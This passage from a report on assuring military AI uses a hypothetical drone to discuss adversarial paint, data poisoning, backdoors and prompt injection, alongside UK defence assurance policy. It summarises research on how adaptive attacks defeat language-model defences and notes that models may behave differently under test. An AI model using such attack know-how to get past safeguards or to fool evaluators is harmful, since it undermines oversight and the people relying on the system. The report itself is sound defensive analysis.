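The trials are no more informative about evasion attacks if the test pictures contain no vehicles that an enemy has painted. Suppose that in service 1% of vehicles carry hostile paint, and the paint works on 90% of them. If the drone fails on 0.1% of the other vehicles, its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1%

This is ten times the bound from the trials, and nearly all of it comes from the hostile vehicles. The evaluator was right about the vehicles in the test, but the drone now meets a different mixture.

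The enemy chooses the hostile share, so the evaluator cannot measure the 1% and add it to the operational profile as a fixed fact. While the enemy is unsure whether the paint works, a few crews may try it. Once the enemy knows that it works, it can paint every vehicle it has, so data from last month's patrols would be a poor guide to next month's. If the hostile share rises to 20%, the same calculation gives an overall failure rate of about 18%.

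The average also doesn't show which vehicles the drone gets wrong. Out of 1,000 vehicles, ten are painted and the drone misses nine of them. If those ten are the only armoured vehicles in the area, the drone has missed nearly everything it was there to find. Yet a failure rate of about 1% would meet the drone's original specification, which allowed five errors in every 100 vehicles.

Official wording doesn't always separate the two cases. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the National Academies committee quotes, requires testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The tests are meant to give sufficient confidence that the "probability and consequences of failures" are as small as possible. The directive is right to include the adversary, but evaluators can't assign a probability to failure under attack until they have decided what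 the adversary can do and how often.

### What test evidence takes for granted

The 3,000 trials are therefore a good reason to fly the drone only if several other things are true, and security staff have to establish most of them.

If someone has tampered with the training data, the drone may contain a weakness that they already know how to exploit and that random testing will almost certainly miss.

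The test set must be intact as well. An attacker who can edit it could remove every picture of a marked vehicle, or change the answers so that "car" counts as correct for an armoured vehicle. The National Academies committee warns that manipulated test data can leave important situations untested, and wants evaluators to isolate the model, the test data and the testing tools. The tools matter because an attacker who controls the program that counts errors can falsify the results without changing any pictures. An attacker who can only read the test set still learns which conditions the evaluators have left out.

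Finally, the model on the drone must be the model that the evaluator tested. Someone could replace it between the trials and the first flight. Comparing hashes would catch this, unless the attacker can also replace the recorded hash. The model must also behave in service as it did under test, but language models that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

An assurance case for the drone should therefore make a claim about each of these points and give evidence for each claim. If the case includes 3,000 test results but only asserts that the data are secure, that assertion is the weakest part of the argument. A reviewer would learn more by asking who could edit the test set than by requesting another 3,000 trials.

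Medical device regulation offers a precedent. Qi and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. Manufacturers could in principle have treated attackers as one more cause of harm under the existing rules, but regulators evidently did not think they could rely on manufacturers to do so.

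### Evidence that a defence works

Security staff depend on assurance in turn. Suppose they fit the drone's ground station with a filter meant to stop prompt injection through outside messages. The filter is a security feature in the Orange Book's sense. Judging whether it works is a matter of assurance, and that judgement depends heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat the filter.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tried hard to break twelve published defences for language models. Some of these were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's own safeguards. The developers of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally tested against a fixed list of known attacks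 or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker respond to each defence. Their three automated methods proposed inputs, scored the results and used the most promising attempts to produce new ones. They also held a contest for human attackers. They assumed, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century, that the attacker might know how the defence worked. They also assumed that the attacker might have plenty of computing power.

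| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Added instructions remind the model which text to trust or what to refuse | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| Filtering | A separate model screens inputs or outputs | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor |
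| Secret knowledge | The system runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; every case for Data Sentinel |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. On a standard set, the success rate against the first two prompting defences was as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues compared the automated search with the contestants on a subset of cases. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

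The tests differed, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also apply to a well-informed attacker. For instance, the automated search used against the filters had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which an outsider sending messages to the ground station probably would not have. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. But a defence ministry has to plan for attackers with time, money and perhaps a copy of the filter, so the higher figures are more relevant to it.

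The problem also affects systems that interpret images. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have regularly broken published defences against altered images by using variations on known attacks. A supplier who shows that a drone withstands last year's painted patterns therefore hasn't shown that it will withstand new ones. The National Academies committee likewise found in 2023 that defences trained on known attacks were not effective against new ones.

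The rule of three does not give a valid bound for such a defence. If 3,000 attacks from a fixed list all fail, the evaluator cannot conclude that at most 0.1% of future attacks will succeed, because the next attacker will study the failures and try something that is not on the list. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so its value depends on how strong the attempted attacks were.

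### Naming the attacker

Later research supports this, though the effect is not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of several defences on a small language model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

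*RAISED* (2026), which describes another defence, limits its claim to fixed attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that failed, but the attack never received a signal it could use to improve. The paper therefore says that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves the question open. A buyer can use a claim like this because it is clear which attacks the evidence covers.

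The attacker's strength matters as much as the method. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent defences seemed effective because attacks that people had devised in a public contest now succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team built an automated attacker from eight pairs of AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts in all. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request.

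When weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon held out in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. It held out in 87 when the attacker was another copy of Argon, and in 66 when that attacker had the full number of attempts. In one comparison, letting a weaker attacker read Argon's reasoning reduced the number from 100 to 92. A supplier who reports that a system "resists prompt injection" therefore also needs to tell the buyer which attacker the test used, how many attempts it had and what it could see. The researchers had switched off the defences that surround the model in normal use, so the finished product may do better.

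Defences that don't depend on a model's judgement can be easier to trust. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against more than 20,000 attacks designed to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

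The 15,000 failed attacks are only part of the reason for confidence in that check. An engineer can also read its short, ordinary code and work out what it will block, much as the Orange Book called for evaluators to analyse a small protective mechanism. But such a check works only when someone can describe exactly what to block. It could stop a report that contained a password, but no one knows how to write an equally simple rule for recognising an armoured vehicle under deceptive paint.

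A defence also has to leave the system useful. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture, so no alteration to a picture can change its answer. A filter that rejected suspicious pictures from the drone might also reject pictures of vehicles in fog, and the National Academies committee found that making models more robust to attack often reduces their performance. If the security staff retrain the drone's model to resist painted patterns, the results of the 3,000 trials no longer apply to it. The accuracy testers must repeat the trials, and the security staff must then protect the new test set.

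### What remains separate

Security measures do not prevent failures caused by fog. The National Academies committee includes heavy rain and fog in its definition of "AI corruption", alongside deliberate attacks, but the remedy for fog is better training data or a narrower operating scope, even if an enemy chooses to move in it. Security measures also do not correct a specification that left out vehicles under trees. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is well protected against data breaches but unsafe because it is biased.

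A stolen model, however, may still work perfectly, so the results of the 3,000 trials remain valid after a theft. Assessing the risk of theft requires evidence about who can reach the server and whether anyone has copied the file, which accuracy testers have no reason to collect. The same is true of secret training pictures, which could reveal where the army has been flying.

Stealing a model can still make later attacks easier. The committee thought that attacks needing free access to a model were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But an enemy with a stolen copy has that access and can test paint patterns in private until one makes the copy output "lorry".

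## The British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI

If accuracy testers and security staff need each other's evidence, someone has to require both sets and someone has to read them together. The British Ministry of Defence tries to arrange this for projects that include AI through JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication, which is a rulebook for the whole department. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the rules, in which "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. Part 2 contains guidance. Chapter 7 of Part 1 covers security, after quality and safety, and chapter 9 is devoted to AI assurance.

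The rules clearly apply to the drone, because the ministry's first example of AI within their scope is software that recognises objects for surveillance and reconnaissance. They probably also apply to the language model in the ground station. The ministry exempts common office tools when their output carries little risk, but a daily report that left out a road could send a patrol the wrong way.

The ministry defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system's "safe, secure and correct operation" in a given context, so the term covers both kinds of claim. One of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI also requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". A reliable drone labels vehicles within acceptable limits of error, and a robust one responds sensibly to inputs outside its intended design. Security includes protection against both adversaries and accidental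 data loss. The ministry would therefore count a technician's mistaken deletion of the training pictures as a security failure, but Lin and colleagues would not, because they separate safety from security by intent.

### Security in chapter 7

The Ministry of Defence requires a "Secure by Design" approach (paragraph 195), in which teams deal with security from when they define a system until they dispose of it. The detailed rules are in internal policies, but the published text has a placeholder where their titles should be, so a supplier can tell that other security rules apply to the drone but not which ones.

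The ministry warns that traditional ways of managing security risk may not be enough because AI changes quickly. It wants "continuous assurance of system security", which means monitoring, hardening and improving the system throughout its life, and says a system may need to defend and monitor itself. For instance, the drone might block its own takeoff if the hash of its weights had changed. "Assurance" here includes strengthening the protection as well as collecting evidence about it, so its meaning is closer to that of the Pentagon's old term "information assurance" than to its meaning in chapter 9.

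Paragraph 197 requires security analyses to cover attempts to interfere with the AI's performance as well as conventional risks. The ministry's examples include an AI that gives an incorrect output "due to a misleading input", which is what happens with the painted vehicle. The requirement would resolve the dispute between the two teams, since a British security team couldn't hand the problem back merely because nobody had broken into the server. The team must also consider the security of the training data, since poisoned data can make a system behave unsafely.

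Paragraphs 79 to 81, under the principle of reliability, describe the analysis. The team must look for reasonable threats to the development environment, the supply chain and the data, and put appropriate guards in place. It should reduce the "attack surface", meaning the points where an attacker could reach the system. For the drone, these include the camera, the radio link and the server that sends software updates. The team must report every remaining known vulnerability to the person who owns the risk.

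The word "known" is important because a team that hasn't tried hard to break the drone will have little to report. Part 1 doesn't mention red-teaming, though the internal security policies may require it. Tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can look almost perfect until someone adapts an attack to it.

### Assurance in chapter 9

The Ministry of Defence treats AI assurance as an overlay on its existing methods for ordinary software (paragraph 205). Teams keep using those methods and add whatever the AI requires.

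The main gap is in tracing requirements. The ministry acknowledges that developers often cannot trace them into a model that has learned its task from data. Developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement, such as labelling each vehicle correctly (paragraph 144).

This is one source of what the ministry calls "assurance risk", the risk "associated with the assurance process itself" (paragraph 206). The other sources are imprecise requirements, excessive complexity, behaviour that is unpredictable in particular cases, and adaptive behaviour. Assurance risk is the risk that the people checking the drone will reach the wrong conclusion about how often it mislabels vehicles, or will be unable to reach one, which is separate from the risk of mislabelling itself.

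The ministry expects that in some applications these problems will present too much risk, and "in such cases AI must not be adopted". A project could therefore fail because nobody can show how well the drone works, even if it works well. The causes on the ministry's list are all features of the technology or the requirements rather than the work of an attacker, but the idea applies equally to tampering. If a backdoor has about a 99.7% chance of going undetected in 3,000 trials, much of the risk comes from relying on trials, which are the wrong way to look for it.

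The ministry also accepts that AI will make mistakes. Some systems can tolerate some incorrect outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable, and requiring every output to be correct could unnecessarily sacrifice the benefits of AI (paragraph 207). This argument makes sense for scattered errors, such as a drone occasionally misidentifying a lorry as a car, but less so when an enemy can choose which vehicles the drone misidentifies.

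A similar difficulty affects comparisons with people. Where AI replaces a human or an older system, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before (paragraph 208). The ministry's example is route planning, in which failure should be no more likely than when a person planned the route. Suppose that human analysts mislabel 3% of vehicles whatever their paint, while the drone mislabels 1% of ordinary vehicles and 90% of those with hostile paint. If h is the share of vehicles with hostile paint, the drone's error rate equals the analysts' when

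1% × (1 − h) + 90% × h = 3%, which gives h ≈ 2.2%

The drone is better than the analysts when fewer than about one vehicle in 45 carries the paint, and worse when more do. A team that compared the two only on ordinary vehicles could therefore make the wrong decision, even if its results for those vehicles were accurate.

Paragraph 209 requires teams to assure the system's behaviour wherever it might reasonably be expected to leave its operating scope, and the ministry notes that in defence an adversary may be the cause. Teams must also consider whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A drone that fails safe might stop labelling vehicles and send the operator plain pictures, while one that fails operational might keep labelling them with a warning. Neither choice is always better. If a painted vehicle reliably makes the drone fail safe, for example, the enemy can use paint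 to turn the labelling software off.

### Where security evidence enters the safety case

The directive has separate chapters on security and assurance, but the Ministry of Defence uses some of the same evidence for both. Paragraph 196 requires teams to analyse security risks unique to AI, such as data poisoning, as early as practicable, and then to include them in the relevant safety cases and risk assessments. This would help with the problem Zhao described in the safety case for a self-driving car. A safety case for using the drone on patrol would need evidence that nobody had poisoned its training pictures.

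Safety staff's risk analyses should also consider how others will predictably behave in "both benign and adversarial environments" (paragraph 193), including when the system goes beyond its operating scope. For the drone, this means expecting an enemy convoy to travel in fog or park under trees. This requirement is only a "should", whereas the security team "must" analyse misleading inputs. The compulsory hazard analysis in paragraph 141 partly makes up for the difference, since a footnote extends it to security hazards.

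Data provenance, the record of where data came from and who has handled them, serves both assurance and security. The ministry requires teams to assure and record it from collection until the AI receives the data (paragraph 161). Paragraph 202 extends this to all training and testing data, whoever supplied them, because the data must be fit for purpose, must not contain "adversarially introduced vulnerabilities", and must meet legal and ethical obligations.

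For example, the record might show that a contractor took 400 of the drone's training pictures in a desert and stored them on an open server. The accuracy testers would learn that the pictures are a poor guide to European farmland, and the security staff would learn that a stranger could have changed them. But the record would not show whether anyone did. Even a complete record can miss poisoned data, because an honest photographer may have taken pictures of vehicles that an enemy had already marked. Provenance narrows the search for poisoned data, but someone still has to examine the data and the model.

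Civilian products need another check. If the army bought the drone from a company that makes it for counting traffic, the army would have to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the company designed for and those the army expects (paragraph 36), and then test for any loss of performance. The ministry draws particular attention to malign action by an adversary, which a traffic authority would have little reason to consider.

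Under the British arrangement, security is a separate discipline whose results go to safety staff. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office, instead places cybersecurity test reports under a single top-level claim.

### The drone's failures under the directive

The table lists the main paragraphs that apply to each way in which the drone could fail.

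| Failure | Paragraphs | What the ministry requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 75, 170–171, 179 | Define the operating scope, test up to its edges, show safe behaviour beyond it and monitor conditions in service |
| Specification that leaves out vehicles under trees | 145, 169–170 | State the full operating context and check the system against users' needs |
| Painted pattern | 79–81, 197, 209 | Analyse misleading inputs, add protection and report remaining weaknesses |
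| Poisoned data or a backdoor | 161, 196–197, 202 | Record provenance, protect the data and include the risk in safety cases |
| Prompt injection in the ground station | 79–81, 197 | Analyse it as another kind of misleading input |
| Stolen model | 168, 195, 197 | Protect the model at least as well as any classified data behind it |
| Retrained model, or one moved to different hardware | 172, 175–176 | Test old and new behaviour again and account for differences between systems |

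Two of the entries depend on how a project team reads the rules. The first is the painted pattern, because paragraph 209 applies only when the system leaves its operating scope. If the scope is "daylight, clear air and farmland in summer", a painted vehicle on a sunny July morning is inside it. The security analysis in paragraph 197 would still be required, but the assurance team could overlook the paint. If the team instead defined the scope to exclude hostile paint, it would have to show that the drone behaves safely when it encounters such paint (paragraph 171). The people monitoring the drone would also need a way to detect the paint, which may be as hard as labelling the vehicle correctly.

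The second is theft. Under paragraph 168, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and the team must consider whether combining the data calls for a higher one. Thousands of individually harmless pictures might together reveal where the army has been flying. The rule gives the drone's weights a minimum of protection, which few of the rival definitions of assurance do. But if the developers used only unclassified pictures, the rule sets no minimum and protection depends on the general security rules, even though the finished model would be just as useful to an enemy who wanted to test paint against it.

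The directive does not mention prompt injection by name. This is understandable because it also covers older kinds of AI, and "misleading input" is broad enough to include prompt injection. Still, a team that thought of misleading inputs only as altered pictures could miss an instruction hidden in a message.

### Who owns the risk

The Ministry of Defence gives the final judgement on all these failures to a "risk owner", whom projects identify under the ministry's existing rules for managing risk. Throughout the AI's life, risk owners must judge whether the evidence is adequate (paragraph 6). Designers must tell them about known vulnerabilities and about failures they could not design out (paragraphs 81–82). Evidence on fog and evidence on paint should therefore reach the same person. This is the directive's best answer to the problem of two teams each following their own instructions, but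 it works only if that person understands both kinds of evidence or has advisers who do.

Uses of AI that carry more ethical risk need more senior oversight. Each use needs an ethical risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact. The organisation running the project, such as the Army, can approve a use rated minor or moderate. A major risk needs oversight at the level of the whole department, for instance from the committees that approve military requirements and investments. A severe or critical risk goes to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

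The rating measures residual risk, which the ministry defines as the severity that remains if controls are "in place and working as intended" (paragraph 88). Suppose the drone's weakness to paint would count as a major risk, but the supplier adds a filter that rejects suspicious pictures. If everyone assumes that the filter works, the rating might fall to moderate, and the Army itself could approve the drone. The drone would then receive less scrutiny because of a filter that no one had properly attacked, even though more scrutiny might have exposed the filter's flaws. Project teams could avoid this by testing the filter against an adaptive attacker before they rate the risk.

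Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a drone moves from its developers to the Army, the Army's officer must "understand and accept the risk of using the product" (paragraph 102). Each organisation's executive board must send the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by auditable evidence.

### The senior officers' first year

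By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated such officers, from the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office, which makes nautical charts. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which reviews their work, the officers set up processes for developing, testing and certifying AI but leave that work to others. They also oversee training and make sure that serious concerns reach the right people. They are not responsible for "system-level assurance". Most risks remain at the local level, where the senior official in charge of a project decides which to pass upwards.

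This is compatible with the 2024 directive, since an officer can accept a risk that other people have assessed, but the officer's decision is only as reliable as their assessment. An annual statement could truthfully report that the Army has a process for assuring drones without showing whether anyone had searched a particular drone's model for a backdoor.

The Ministry of Defence follows Dstl's definition of assurance, but it repeatedly describes the risks of AI as legal, safety and ethical, without including security. The senior officers consult cyber specialists, and the ministry recommends aligning supplier questionnaires with its Secure by Design principles. But the officers' work seems to have developed mainly from the ethical side of the directive, and security staff probably report through their own channels.

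The ministry says its progress is at a "formative stage". Some organisations have adapted the central assurance framework to their own work, while a minority reported that they were not yet using AI. In their statements, all the officers said the greatest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, which is a serious problem for a directive that relies so heavily on the judgement of risk owners. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned that those without enough expertise could duplicate work and frustrate suppliers. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines the supplier problem through interviews and focus groups.

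The ministry reviewed itself and gave no figures for how many systems it had assured, delayed or rejected, so its conclusion that the level of governance "matches the level of AI activity" is difficult to check.

### The practitioner's handbook

The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance across the ministry, has published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help teams apply the directive. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook follows an AI system through its life and treats assurance as a repeated cycle. It includes a process map showing what teams should do, what evidence they need and when they should refer a problem upwards.

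Much of the evidence goes into standard documents called cards. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a system card describes the wider system and its environment. The drone's model card might record that all the model's training pictures show summer farmland and that certain paint patterns fool the model. The system card would add that the pictures travel over a particular radio link and that a language model summarises the results, which creates a risk of prompt injection that the model card would not show.

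Whittaker relates the handbook's assurance material to chapters 7 to 9 of the directive together, which suggests that in practice assurance includes security, safety and quality. If so, the handbook divides these subjects differently from the directive's chapter headings. This is probably better for project teams, who need one set of evidence. The part of the handbook on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

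Outsiders can see less of Part 2. It includes an ethical risk assessment toolkit that is not available to the general public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a training website made with Dstl. Suppliers have to ask their contacts in the ministry or Dstl for access. The toolkit includes a primer of five questions for teams starting a project, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*.

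### How much evidence is enough

The most important objection to the directive is that it never defines sufficient evidence. The Ministry of Defence expressly declines to provide a scale of dependability. Confidence must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", guards must be "appropriate" and threats "reasonable". Two risk owners could therefore follow the rules, read the same file on the drone and reach opposite decisions.

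Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, the first being the adequacy of evidence and argument. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive provides a foundation for governance, but that using it well will require better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities.

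Training material does not fill the gap for security. AI Knowledge Tree's *Measuring Security* says that how much security is enough depends on the system's use, the consequences of failure and the adversary. It recommends protection that is proportionate to the risk and reduces it to an acceptable level. This advice is sensible, but it isn't specific enough for a risk owner to decide whether a drone that resisted 50 attempted attacks is ready to fly.

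Civilian rules have the same weakness. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) compares British and European requirements for AI in public services and finds that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The researchers also had a language model sort 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 policy topics. They compared its answers with human labels, across eight configurations, and across five identical runs. Each comparison tests something different, and a public body could choose any of them as its measure of dependability.

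The directive's approach is partly defensible. In a cover note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were "necessarily still in development". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. The directive also covers everything from personnel software to autonomous vehicles, so a single threshold would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Dstl adds that more assurance requires more evidence and costs more, which is a good reason not to demand the same amount of every system.

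These points justify leaving out a universal number, but the security claim should still be more precise. For ordinary performance, teams must define clear targets and demonstrate them with a degree of confidence that suits the risk (paragraph 76). Once the drone's team has chosen a target error rate and a confidence level, an evaluator can work out how many trials are needed. The directive doesn't require the team to describe the attacker in similar detail, by stating what the attacker knows and how many attempts the test allowed. The team could do this without any new tool, and risk owners would then at least know what risk they were accepting.

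Some of the missing tools now exist. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the American think tank CSIS, reports that the Defence AI Centre has an assurance framework with a standard model card and a risk assessment process. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that the centre also runs the AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026. The arena tests models on realistic missions with varied inputs and under adversarial conditions, so it can produce evidence about both how well models perform and how they respond to attack.

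CSIS found two gaps after that point. The ministry had not defined how arena results should feed into assurance once a system is in service, and it had not turned the directive's requirement to monitor performance into concrete contract terms. If the drone did well in the arena and an enemy changed its paint six months later, the army would have a duty to notice the resulting decline in performance, but the supplier might have no contractual duty to help.

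The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026. CSIS still treated Part 1 as the current directive in its 2026 brief. On 10 June 2026, in the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary, John Healey, and other defence leaders promised a new strategic approach to AI. They also promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI, but did not mention revising JSP 936.

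They also plan to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Faster testing would be useful, particularly if it included attacks that adapt to each model. But the directive defines dependability for a particular context, and a rapid test of the drone's model could not cover every landscape or every pattern an enemy might paint, so the army would still have to decide where to fly the drone and whom it expected to meet there.

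## How British defence and security bodies check AI bought from outside

The army may buy the drone's model from a company that paid a second company to label the training pictures and started from a third company's general-purpose vision model. The evidence about fog, paint and theft is then spread across several organisations, some of which have reasons not to share it. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed a way for British national security bodies to collect and judge this evidence. The proposal came from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and drew on interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives in 2023.

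A system counts as third-party AI if at least one stage of its design, development or deployment happens partly or wholly outside the organisation that will use it. Under this definition, a military drone would qualify even if the army trained the model itself and bought only the labels for its training data.

### A definition in three parts

Powell and Oswald define AI assurance as the processes for evaluating and communicating, throughout a system's life, how far it meets three conditions:

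- it does everything its makers say it will do, and "nothing it shouldn't do"
- it complies with the values of the organisation using it and with established ethical principles
- it is legal and suits the particular use

This definition resembles the British government's but adds law and values. It covers attacks only through the words "nothing it shouldn't do". A drone that reports a painted armoured vehicle as a lorry, or one with a backdoor, is doing something it shouldn't. The definition doesn't obviously cover theft of the weights, because theft doesn't change the drone's behaviour.

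The interviewees disagreed about whether assurance was mainly about security and performance or about legal compliance and ethics. Some national security officials had stopped using the word "assurance" because it could give false confidence if nobody explained the remaining risk. Powell and Oswald wanted a separate framework for national security partly because earlier British work on assurance had not dealt adequately with adversarial attacks.

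### The system card

Their main tool is a system card, a standard document that the supplier and the customer ideally fill in together. They chose it over model cards and full assurance arguments. A model card describes only the model, not the safeguards around it, and an official complained that people filling one in could "just write down an opinion". A full assurance argument is a flowchart that runs from claims down to evidence. It puts more pressure on suppliers to support what they say, but it takes a lot of work to write and makes systems hard to compare.

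Powell and Oswald call the completed card an assurance case, though it is looser than the kind Dstl describes. The card collects evidence under fixed headings, and reviewers mostly have to judge for themselves whether that evidence makes a good argument. The table shows which headings concern the drone's behaviour and which concern attacks. The card has six parts, and the fourth takes up two rows.

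| Part of the card | What goes in it | Behaviour or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, people responsible, suppliers, and red, amber or green ratings | Both |
| Mission and legal compliance | Permitted and prohibited uses, legal basis, alternatives without AI, licence terms | Behaviour |
| Supply chain | Who did each stage, where the data, hardware and models came from, and a risk assessment | Both |
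| Performance | Error measures, results on unfamiliar inputs, incidents in service | Behaviour |
| Security | Compliance with standards, red-teaming reports, plans for storing data, remaining risks | Attack |
| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | Mostly behaviour |
| Iterative requirements | Staff skills, monitoring, dates of updates and reviews | Mostly behaviour, though monitoring could reveal an attack |

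The performance part requires two measures that show more than an error rate. Precision is the share of the drone's "armoured vehicle" labels that are right, and recall is the share of real armoured vehicles that it finds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are armoured, and the drone labels 12 vehicles as armoured, 9 of them correctly. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. If the enemy then paints all ten and the drone finds only one, recall drops to 10%, though the overall error rate is still only about 1%. Recall is therefore a good measure of how much paint can reduce detection, but only if the test includes painted vehicles.

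The instructions are less strict on security than on performance. Performance evidence "should include" the measures above, whereas security evidence "may include" the items in the table. So a supplier could offer a certificate and a plan for storing data without anyone having tested the drone by attacking it. Powell and Oswald recognise that this part is provisional. Many of the relevant standards were still drafts, and one official told them that the field needed "way, way more research".

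The supply chain part is the most useful for connecting the two kinds of evidence because, like the Ministry of Defence's rule on provenance, it serves both accuracy testers and security staff. Powell and Oswald also suggest asking who else buys from the supplier. If the company sells the same vision model abroad, a foreign army could test paint patterns on a copy it bought legally, and protecting the British copy would not prevent this.

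They propose a short list of approved techniques, with guidance on choosing between them, rather than a single checklist of tests for all systems, because agencies control different stages of development. For example, an agency that controls only the last stage can have testers attack the finished drone, while one that controls the design can require secure methods from the start. The list is more realistic than a checklist, but two suppliers might submit evidence that is difficult to compare.

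### What each side hides from the other

The national security customer has secrets that the supplier needs to test the system properly. The army may not want to reveal where the drone will fly, which vehicles it will look for or what its own aerial pictures show. The supplier then has to guess the operational profile, and might test the drone on open roads when the real patrol route is mostly woodland.

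Suppliers also withhold information. They worry about losing intellectual property if they disclose how a model works, and some will not discuss their training data because of copyright. The army can still test the drone on pictures and count the wrong labels, but it cannot check undisclosed training data for poisoning. One official called data provenance the "biggest issue" with AI from third parties.

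Powell and Oswald suggest several ways round this. At least one person at the supplier should ideally have security clearance, so that the two sides can talk openly about sensitive uses. The supplier could place its intellectual property in escrow with a trusted third party, where auditors could examine it. The customer will usually need to run its own performance tests, because the supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use.

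Contracts can compel some disclosure. "Contract is king", as a police lawyer told them. They recommend clauses that:

- allow audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party
- require records of where data came from
- oblige the supplier to report and fix faults, and to preserve a copy of the system as it was when harm occurred
- reveal other customers who might raise security concerns
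- limit how far the supplier can use the customer's data to improve its products

A warranty, the supplier's formal promise that something is true, might replace some disclosure, but Powell and Oswald doubt that this is always enough for national security. They are right, because compensation would come too late to protect a patrol that had already encountered the armoured column. An agency that buys a product off the shelf may not even have a warranty, and would have to fill in as much of the card as it could itself.

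Someone in the customer's organisation must then review the evidence, and the card requires different people to fill it in and to assess it. One interviewee wanted a board of technical, legal and ethical experts to advise a senior official. But such experts are scarce, and board members may not want to be accountable for a system that none of them fully understands.

Reviewers also need to know what would make them reject a system. Powell and Oswald ask whether a supplier's refusal to reveal its training data should be a red flag, but do not answer. For the drone, it probably should be. A rare backdoor would very likely go undetected in 3,000 trials, so more testing by the army would not make up for the missing information.

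### Practice in 2025

To find out what organisations were doing, Karner and colleagues reviewed government guidance and public information on the assurance market, and carried out 15 interviews with people from government and industry between August and October 2025. They adopted Powell and Oswald's definition, but found that in practice assurance meant "different things to different people". Some meant narrow technical testing, some a compliance process, and others something broader. An army that ordered "assurance" for its drone might get a count of wrong labels when it wanted testers to attack the model. Some buyers apparently assume that every system on sale has already passed such checks.

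The security agencies seemed well ahead of the armed forces in AI assurance. They adopted AI early, when few companies sold assurance, and had the skills to build their own processes. They still do most assurance work themselves and buy outside tools for specialised tests. One interviewee said that assurance in national security was "generally done well".

Interviewees said defence had "pockets of excellence" in testing and legal review, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". Its governance is more fragmented because it is much larger, and it lacks technical staff and secure computing. Attitudes may also be a problem. One interviewee said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" when they could be delivering something. Police forces varied too, and many were at an early stage.

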